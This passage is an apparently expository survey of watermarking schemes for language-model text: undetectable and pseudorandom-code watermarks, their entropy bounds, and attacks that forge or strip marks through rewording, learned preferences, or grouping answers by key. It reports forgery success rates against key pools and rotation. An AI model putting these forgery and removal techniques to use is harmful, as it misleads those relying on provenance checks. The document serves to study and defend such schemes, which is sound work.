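(8 / ln 2) × λ × √ℓ

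bits of empirical entropy. The square root appears because chance variation in the score grows with the square root of the length. At λ = 20, the requirement is about 230.8 × √ℓ bits. If every binary token is a fair coin toss, the stretch contains ℓ bits, so ℓ must be at least 230.8², or about 53,000 binary tokens. For a complete answer, the factor is 4 / ln 2 and the length falls to about 13,300.

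Real language has far less entropy than this. If an ordinary token carries one bit of entropy and takes up 17 binary tokens, the bound for an excerpt is about 900,000 ordinary tokens, longer than most novels. Christ and colleagues mention that encoding common tokens with fewer bits would reduce the number of binary tokens.

These figures are bounds from a proof, not measurements. The scoring rule implies that detection would usually succeed much earlier. With fair coin tosses, the expected score of a complete answer reaches the threshold after about 830 marked bits, so the detector would succeed roughly half the time with about 850 bits, including the seed. The published bound on false alarms is also loose. For a text of L bits it is L × (4/5)^λ, which is about 150 for the 13,300-bit text and so guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. Calculating directly from the distribution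 of the scores gives a false alarm rate below one in a billion.

A real system would need λ to be larger than 20, because with λ = 20 the key has only about a million possible values and a seed could repeat within about a thousand answers.

### Speed, editing and the lack of experiments

The detector for excerpts is slow because it has to try every combination of possible positions for the start of the seed, the end of the seed and the end of the marked text after it. The number of combinations grows with the cube of the text's length and is about 25 trillion for 53,000 binary tokens. The detector for complete answers only has to try each possible end of the seed, which takes about 90 million scores for 13,300 binary tokens.

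Editing also damages the watermark easily. Changing a word in the seed breaks the mark in the text that follows, and inserting or deleting a word after the seed shifts all later positions and makes their scores random. Christ and Gunn write that this scheme, like Aaronson's and green lists, works only if many sufficiently long stretches of the answer survive unchanged. Christ and colleagues also prove that someone with sufficiently powerful access to the model can remove any undetectable watermark, using a number of queries proportional to the text's length.

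There is little practical evidence against these worries. Wu and colleagues criticise the scheme for lacking experiments on how well its detector works. Both the paper that introduced the scheme and Christ and Gunn's paper on pseudorandom codes contain proofs but no measurements.

### Text with little entropy

A better design could shorten the texts, but no design can undetectably mark an answer that has almost no entropy. Suppose the model answers a question with "yes" or "no". The detector must reject both words, since people write them all the time. The marked model would have to write something else for the detector to accept its answer, and the observer would notice.

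Christ and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a scheme marks a noticeable share of answers whose empirical entropy is at most t bits, an observer can detect it with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t, roughly thousands for 10 bits and millions for 20. No undetectable watermark can therefore mark short factual answers.

High average entropy doesn't make a model's answers easy to watermark undetectably if most of them are predictable. A model that ends its answer immediately 99% of the time and otherwise writes 10,000 random bits has more than 100 bits of entropy per answer on average, but an undetectable watermark can mark only about 1% of its answers. The scheme therefore measures the entropy of each answer as the model writes it, which is possible because the software has access to the model's probabilities at every step. Most older schemes for hiding messages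 in innocent-looking text had no such access, so they either assumed there was enough entropy or lost their security when there wasn't.

The same paper also describes a simpler scheme that needs only 6λ bits of entropy, whatever the text's length. At λ = 20, this is 120 bits. The software generates whole answers until it finds one for which the keyed function returns b zeros, and the detector checks for the same zeros. This takes about 2^b attempts, and the false alarm rate is 2^−b, so a rate of about one in a thousand requires generating about a thousand answers for each one delivered. Christ and colleagues leave open how to combine this low entropy requirement with fast generation and negligible false alarms.

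### Pseudorandom codes

An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a recipient can still read it after some bits change. In Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes, only the key holder can see this structure. To everyone else, the encoded strings, called codewords, look like coin tosses, however many they collect. The watermark uses a new codeword for each answer, or several for a long one, so it doesn't need a seed in the text.

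A simple pseudorandom code starts with ℓ random bits and computes each later bit from the key and the previous ℓ bits. Christ and Gunn observe that earlier context-based watermarks, including the one with the seed, contain a similar code. Raising ℓ reduces one of the code's weaknesses but worsens the other. The opening bits start to repeat after about 2^(ℓ/2) codewords, and the code tolerates errors only if they affect far fewer than one in ℓ bits. With ℓ = 20, repeats appear after about a thousand codewords. With ℓ = 128, they practically never appear, but an error in every 128th bit is already too many.

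Their main construction instead uses secret parity checks. A parity check is a small set of positions, such as the 3rd, 17th and 40th, that must contain an even number of 1s. The software picks a random string that satisfies all the checks, then flips some bits at random to produce a codeword. The key holder counts the satisfied checks. Unrelated text satisfies about half of them, while a codeword satisfies more, even after further errors.

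The number of positions in each check has to balance secrecy against robustness. If each bit is wrong with probability q, a check on t positions holds with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2q)^t

The table applies this formula to a codeword of 10,000 bits.

| Positions per check | Possible checks | Satisfied with 10% errors | Satisfied with 30% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 170 billion | 75.6% | 53.2% |
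| 13 | 1.6 × 10⁴² | 52.7% | 50.0003% |

An observer could find the secret checks by searching through 170 billion possibilities, but not through 10⁴², the number of possibilities when each check covers 13 positions. At an error rate of 30%, however, checks that long are satisfied only 50.0003% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the shorter ones. A key holder with 9,900 checks can easily recognise 52.7% but cannot recognise 50.0003%, because chance moves the satisfied share by about half a percentage point. Christ and Gunn let the number of positions per check grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length, so for long enough codewords the key holder can detect the watermark and an observer still can't find the checks.

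The watermark then biases each bit of text toward the corresponding bit of the codeword. Suppose the model gives 1 a probability of 30%. If the codeword has a 1 there, the software raises the probability to 60%, and if it has a 0, the software writes 0. The average is still 30%, and the text differs from the codeword 20% of the time. If the model gives 1 a probability of only 1%, they differ 49% of the time, so bits the model is nearly certain about carry almost no information about the codeword.

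The detector improves on those of seeded watermarks by decoding the text directly instead of searching for a seed, and by tolerating scattered edits. Christ and Gunn prove that in long enough, sufficiently unpredictable text, the mark survives random changes to any fixed share of the bits below one half. With a further assumption, roughly that the text doesn't repeat many words, it also survives random deletions. People don't edit at random, so the proof doesn't cover every kind of editing.

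### A broken assumption

Pseudorandom codes need stronger assumptions than one-way functions, mainly that learning parity with noise is hard. The problem is to recover secret bits from many sums of randomly chosen subsets of them, where each sum is recorded only as odd or even and some records are wrong. School algebra would reveal the secret if there were no errors, but the errors should make the records look random to anyone with realistic computing power.

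Christ and Gunn give two security proofs for their codes. One assumes that learning parity with noise remains hard even for observers with much more computing time than usual. The other relies on the ordinary assumption about that problem and on the planted XOR assumption, that nobody can efficiently tell a random collection of bit strings from one with a hidden parity check.

An earlier version of the paper relied on a false form of the planted XOR assumption. A reviewer pointed out that a published theorem gives an attack when the number of strings grows in proportion to their length. The paper now uses fewer strings, which avoids the attack and leaves its theorems otherwise intact. The first proof never relied on planted XOR. Christ and Gunn also corrected a separate mistake in their argument that the detector recognises long answers with several codewords. This mistake affected the watermark's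 reliability but not its secrecy.

The episode doesn't break the current codes, but it suggests that the second proof deserves less confidence than the first. Christ and Gunn say that planted XOR isn't a standard assumption in cryptography. The seeded scheme relies on a safer assumption, that one-way functions exist, and nearly all of modern cryptography would fail without them.

*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* builds watermarks from machines that move between a limited number of states and produce random outputs as they go. The fixed key sequence is a simple case, with one state for each entry and a path that cycles through them. More complex machines can have several possible next states, so they can produce a greater variety of sequences. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, one of these machines gives an undetectable watermark if a variant of learning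 parity with noise is hard. The proof shows that such a machine exists in theory, which is weaker than evidence that a practical one produces an undetectable watermark.

### Why an undetectable watermark can still be forged

An undetectable watermark hides its presence, its preferences and its key from any efficient observer who sees only text. Someone who had learned which words the key makes more likely could look for them in later answers and so tell watermarked text from ordinary text. The counting methods that worked against green lists therefore can't work here, as long as the assumptions hold. But forging the watermark doesn't always require learning anything about the key or its preferences.

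Christ and Gunn prove that the codewords of a pseudorandom code still look random even if the operator publishes the encoding key, as long as the decoding key stays secret. Anyone could then easily forge the watermark by writing text that the detector accepts, but no one without the decoding key could tell marked text from unmarked.

Even if the writing key is secret, a forger can start from a genuine answer and edit it. Christ and colleagues guarantee that the detector rejects text written independently of the key, but a copied answer isn't independent of it. In the seeded scheme, someone could reverse the meaning of a sentence by replacing a word near the end of the answer with another of the same length in tokens, and most of the score would remain. The more editing a detector tolerates, the more the forger can change. The observer in the undetectability game also has no access to a detector,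 so the game doesn't cover someone who can submit altered texts and see which ones pass.

Preventing forgery therefore takes a separate guarantee. Christ and Gunn add a public procedure that identifies which part of a text the model wrote. They prove that no efficient user can make it label text as the model's when the model didn't write it. The operator also keeps the secret detector, which may still find the watermark in an edited answer even though the public procedure doesn't attribute the altered words to the model. This difference would protect a provider from someone who inserts a false statement into a genuine answer, but only if people treat the secret detector's result as weaker evidence of authorship.

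Other designs, including those in *Let Watermarks Speak* and *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, are meant to make a single watermark both robust and unforgeable. An ordinary digital signature becomes invalid if one character changes, which stops forgery but makes it useless for text that people edit. A robust signature has to remain valid for texts close to the signed one, so the limit on how close they must be also determines how much a forger can change. Even a small allowance may let a forger reverse a sentence's meaning by adding "not".

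## Changing keys, lengthening contexts and what each costs

Operators can make a common type of watermark harder to forge by lengthening its contexts or using several keys, without switching to a new cryptographic design. Longer contexts make each token preference recur less often, and using several keys means that a recurring context doesn't always produce the same preference. Both remedies have counterparts in encryption, but in a watermark they leave the detector with less evidence.

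### Longer contexts

A watermark's context serves the same purpose as a nonce in encryption, but it consists of ordinary words that anyone can edit. If an observer keeps sending the same prompt and each token in the answers has two bits of entropy, twelve tokens have 24 bits. The random number in WEP, the early Wi-Fi standard, also had 24 bits, and it had an even chance of repeating after about 5,000 packets.

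A watermark with a twelve-token context would hardly survive editing, because a token still counts towards the watermark only if it and its whole context are unchanged. The last column of the table assumes that someone changes one token in five at random in a 200-token passage that was 80% green before editing, with a z-score of 8.5.

| Tokens in the context | Tokens that still count | Expected z-score |
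| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 6.8 |
| 1 | 64% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 33% | 2.8 |
| 12 | 5.5% | 0.5 |

Carmona and colleagues measured how much of a watermark's signal is lost under real rewording. They used the probability that the detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses. A drop from 100% to 75% therefore counts as losing half of the signal. The table gives the loss for text from two open models under the most damaging rewording they tried.

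| Watermark | What determines the preference | Signal lost, OPT-1.3B | Signal lost, Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green list | Four preceding tokens | 93% | 80% |
| DiPmark | Preceding tokens | 91% | 92% |
| SynthID-Text | Preceding tokens | 66% | 68% |
| Green list | One preceding token | 37% | 41% |
| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 25% | 22% |
| Unigram | Nothing, the list is fixed | 15% | 18% |

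SynthID-Text probably lost less than the other long-context schemes because its mark was stronger to begin with. On OPT-1.3B, it raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, by 15 points, compared with 3 to 5 for the other two. A strong mark can lose a lot of evidence before the detector starts to misclassify text.

Forgers learned the three schemes that kept most of their signal, succeeding 87% to 100% of the time, compared with at most 9% for the other three. SIR bases its preferences on the text's meaning instead of a short window. Rewording barely changes that meaning, so the preferences survive, but texts with similar meanings share preferences, and a forger can learn those too.

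Jovanović and colleagues dispute that a short context makes a watermark robust. In their tests on long texts, ordinary rewording removed the watermark about 80% of the time when the green list was based on three tokens, and at most about 30% of the time when the scheme's preferences were more stable. Once the person rewording had learned the watermark's preferences, the average removal rate was above 80% for every scheme. Stable preferences therefore protect a watermark from ordinary rewording, but not from someone who has learned those preferences.

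### Several keys at once

In encryption, an old remedy for frequency counting is to give common plaintexts more ciphertexts than rare ones. The company with 1,000 customers could assign 45 ciphertexts to the North, 28 to the South, 17 to the East and 10 to the West, and pick one of the region's ciphertexts at random for each row. Each ciphertext would then appear about ten times, so the thief could no longer tell the regions apart by counting. However, to find its northern customers, the company would have to search for 45 ciphertexts instead of one.

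The software can hide a watermark's preferences in a similar way by picking one of several keys at random for each answer. A word may then be green under some keys and red under others, and the observer's counts show only the average across the keys. The table assumes four keys and reuses the earlier example of a word that would ordinarily follow a context 48 times in 480.

| Keys under which the word is green | Share of words | Expected count |
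| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6% | 85 |
| 3 | 25% | 66 |
| 2 | 38% | 48 |
| 1 | 25% | 30 |
| 0 | 6% | 11 |

A forger can still pick out the words in the top two rows. But a text made of them is about 80% green under every key, whereas a genuine answer is about 80% green under one key and 50% green under the other three. A detector that uses only the best match would accept both texts, but one that compares the keys could easily tell them apart.

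Jovanović and colleagues tested their forger against a pool of keys on SelfHash, the green-list scheme that also hashes the candidate token. The forger again had 30,000 answers in total, so it had fewer for each key. On two sets of prompts, 81% and 78% of forgeries succeeded against three keys, and 68% and 73% against four. They concluded that multiple keys weren't a viable defence at the time. They suggest that the forger often learned different keys' preferences in different contexts, so the keys rarely conflicted. They also cite evidence that when more than a small number of keys are used, comparing many answers reveals roughly what the unmarked model would have written, which makes the watermark easier to remove.

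### Accepting exactly one key

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pool of keys but changes the detector's rule. The detector tests every key and accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one matches. If none match, the text isn't the provider's, and if two or more match, it is probably a forgery.

Their forger learned from 10,000 watermarked answers and tried to write harmful text that the provider's model would refuse to write. An attempt succeeded only if the detector accepted the text and an AI judge found it harmful. The table gives the results for two sets of prompts, with the detector set to an overall false alarm rate of 1%.

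| Keys and rule | SelfHash | Unigram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One key | 75% and 67% | 77% and 64% |
| Four keys, any match accepted | 50% and 42% | 68% and 56% |
| Four keys, exactly one match accepted | 26% and 23% | 16% and 16% |

With SelfHash, about half of the improvement came from spreading the forger's evidence over four keys and half from the new rule. With Unigram, most of it came from the rule, probably because the forger learned words that were green under several keys and so triggered several matches. The rule also kept the forger's success rate to at most 26% with two other green-list schemes. Against a forger who trained a model on marked text, it cut the success rate from 82% to 6% and from 74% to 1%.

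Aremu and colleagues also prove a limit on forgery that doesn't depend on how many answers the forger has collected. Suppose each of r keys matches a forgery with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one matches is then

r p (1 − p)^(r − 1) ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r − 1)

The limit is 50% for two keys and 42% for four, and it stays above 36% however many keys the operator adds. Most of the protection in the four-key tests therefore came from the forgers being unable to aim for a single match, which a better forger might be able to do.

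The proof also relies on strong assumptions, which fail if, for example, the forger learns one key better than the others. In the tests with two keys, forgery of Unigram succeeded 56% of the time on one set of prompts, above the 50% limit, even though success also required the text to be harmful. This is unlikely to be chance if the roughly 500 attempts were independent. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that real forgeries meet the assumptions.

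The rule doesn't stop a forger who can use the detector and keep trying until a text passes. A forger without the detector takes a risk by releasing many forgeries. If half of them match several keys, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten will alert the provider.

Honest users can trigger the same alert. Suppose someone joins two 200-token answers written with different keys, each 80% green under its own key. Under either key, the combined text has about 260 green tokens out of 400, which gives a z-score of 6, so both keys match. People often assemble documents from several answers. Aremu and colleagues recommend that the detector flag such texts for review rather than label them as forgeries.

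### When an observer can sort the answers

A pool of keys protects a watermark only while the observer can't tell which answers share a key. If the observer can tell, the pool has a form of equality leakage that reveals matching keys instead of matching messages. The observer can then study the answers from one key and ignore the rest.

Aremu and colleagues tested SelfHash with four keys by telling a forger which key had marked some of the answers. With 100 labelled answers per key, the forger identified the key of a new answer 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and 6% of forgeries succeeded. With 500 per key, the forger identified the key 77% of the time and 59% of forgeries succeeded. With 5,000 per key, these figures rose to 92% and 65%.

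Real observers wouldn't know which key marked each answer, but answers marked with the same key resemble one another slightly because they share word preferences. With 5,000 unlabelled answers per key, forgers who grouped similar answers succeeded up to 62% of the time against Unigram and 45% against SelfHash. Against SelfHash, success fell to 1% or less when the forgers didn't know the watermark's design, but under Kerckhoffs's principle a watermark should be secure even if they do.

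### The cost of testing many keys

Each extra key adds false alarms. If 100 independent keys each have a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, their combined rate is about 1%. The operator can bring this back to one in 10,000 by requiring a stronger match for each key, but the detector then needs longer texts. The table shows how much longer for a watermark that makes 65% of tokens green. The last column gives the text length at which the expected score reaches the threshold. At that length, the detector finds about half of the marked texts.

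| Keys tested | False alarm rate allowed per key | Threshold (z) | Tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 154 |
| 4 | 1 in 40,000 | 4.06 | 183 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 251 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 350 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 6.36 | 450 |

Using a million keys roughly triples the required text length, which is a surprisingly small increase. However, the calculation relies on false alarm rates being accurate at levels far too low for an operator to check on ordinary text, and repeated phrases can make the true rates higher. In Aremu and colleagues' tests, the detector wrongly rejected only 3% of genuine texts with four keys, compared with none with one key.

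### Two keys within one answer

Switching keys at every token makes detection much harder, because the detector can't test the whole text against one key at a time. Jovanović and colleagues cite an early calculation for two green lists that each contain a quarter of the vocabulary. If the detector counts a token as green when it is on either list, 44% of the tokens in unmarked text count as green. That is a higher share than Jovanović and colleagues saw in marked text.

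TextSeal, Meta's variant of Gumbel sampling, avoids this problem by averaging the scores from its two keys. By default, it uses the second key for one token in ten. Sander and colleagues' analysis implies that the detector then needs about 1.2 times as many tokens as with one key, or twice as many if TextSeal uses both keys equally. By the same reasoning, using 100 keys equally within each answer would require 100 times as many tokens, while using only one of the 100 keys per answer would require about 1.6 times as many.

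The second key makes answers more varied but does little to hide the preferences, because every answer uses the same two keys. When two words are equally likely in a context, two answers choose the same word 91% of the time at the default setting and 75% of the time when the keys are used equally often, compared with 100% under ordinary Gumbel sampling.

Sander and colleagues treat one kind of leak as an advantage. They trained a small model on 2,352 maths solutions that a larger model had written with TextSeal's watermark. The small model picked up the watermark's preferences, and the probability of a result this strong by chance was about 10⁻¹¹⁰. A provider could use this effect to show that a competitor had trained a model on its outputs, but forgers who train models on marked text rely on the same effect. The test used passages from the training data, so it doesn't show that the small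 model could forge the watermark on new topics.

### Changing keys over time

An operator can also rotate keys, using one for a while and then replacing it. The owner of an encrypted database can re-encrypt every entry under the new key and discard the old one, but a watermark operator can't re-mark text that people have already copied and published, so the detector has to keep testing the old keys. A forger who has learned an old key can still write text that passes as an older answer, unless the operator also checks when the text was written.

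With rotation, all answers from the same period share a key. An observer can therefore group answers by date, but has only that period to collect each key's answers. A pool of keys makes grouping harder but gives the observer unlimited time to collect answers. An operator could combine the two by replacing the whole pool at intervals.

How often to rotate keys depends on how quickly a forger learns. Aremu and colleagues discuss rotation but don't test it, and they write that the best interval is unclear. Their single-key results for SelfHash give some indication. At most 9% of harmful forgeries succeeded when the forger had 100 answers. The success rate rose substantially beyond 500 answers, and at 10,000 it was 79% for a forger who had the provider's own model and 63% for one with a weaker model.

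A service that writes a million answers a day and replaces its key after every 500 would use 730,000 keys a year. A detector covering that year would need nearly three times as much text as with one key. If the service changed keys daily, it would use only 365 a year, and the detector would need about 280 tokens instead of the 154 needed with one key, but a determined customer might collect thousands of answers in a day. Giving each customer a separate key would limit this, but the watermark would then identify the customer, which Anthropic says its watermark can't do. A forger could also open several accounts.

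The only evidence about key rotation in a commercial model is indirect. If Desyatirikov's interpretation of his tests on Claude is right, Anthropic kept the same keys for about two months. That would be long enough to collect far more than 10,000 answers.

### KeyedLex

Carmona and colleagues designed KeyedLex as a compromise between preferences that change with every few tokens and preferences that never change. It has four secret green lists and chooses one for each sentence according to the grammar of the previous sentence:

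1. When a sentence ends, the software labels its words as nouns, verbs and so on, and calculates the share of each class.
2. It assigns the sentence to one of four groups with similar grammar. The groups are public and fixed in advance.
3. It uses that group's green list for the next sentence.

"The cat sat on the mat" is one third nouns, one third determiners, one sixth verbs and one sixth prepositions. "The dog lay on the rug" has the same mix, so the same list follows either sentence. Rewording usually changes a sentence's words more than its grammar, so it often leaves the choice of list unchanged.

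The detector can also find the mark when the grammar has changed. It scores each sentence against all four lists, giving more weight to the one that the previous sentence points to, and ignores the lowest-scoring 40% of sentences. Carmona and colleagues set the threshold on unmarked text scored in the same way, so testing four lists doesn't add false alarms. But the detector misses more marked text. At a 1% false alarm rate, it found 87.5% of KeyedLex texts from OPT-1.3B, compared with 98% for Unigram and 99% for the one-token green list.

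The best forgers succeeded 33% of the time on OPT-1.3B and 56% on Mistral-7B, against a detector with a 5% false alarm rate. Rewording removed 53% and 60% of the signal, respectively. Carmona and colleagues judge each watermark by its forgery rate or its signal loss, whichever is worse, and KeyedLex does best. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable. An operator who worries more about forgery might prefer SynthID-Text, which was rarely forged and lost only slightly more signal than KeyedLex.

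The forgery figures also provide little evidence about whether KeyedLex's four lists stay secret. In 10,000 texts of 200 tokens, each list would apply to about 500,000 tokens on average, compared with about 40 for each list in a one-token scheme with a vocabulary of 50,000. An observer should therefore be able to learn KeyedLex's lists much more easily.

Carmona and colleagues gave one forger the true lists, and it still succeeded only 56% of the time on OPT-1.3B. The lists are the only secret part of the design, and anyone who has them could in principle write marked text exactly as the provider does, so this forger evidently used them poorly. When the detector read the text in blocks of 20 tokens instead of sentences, a forger's success rate rose from 30% to 54%. KeyedLex's resistance to forgery therefore seems to come largely from the difficulty of satisfying its detector, and a more skilful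 forger with the same information could probably do better.
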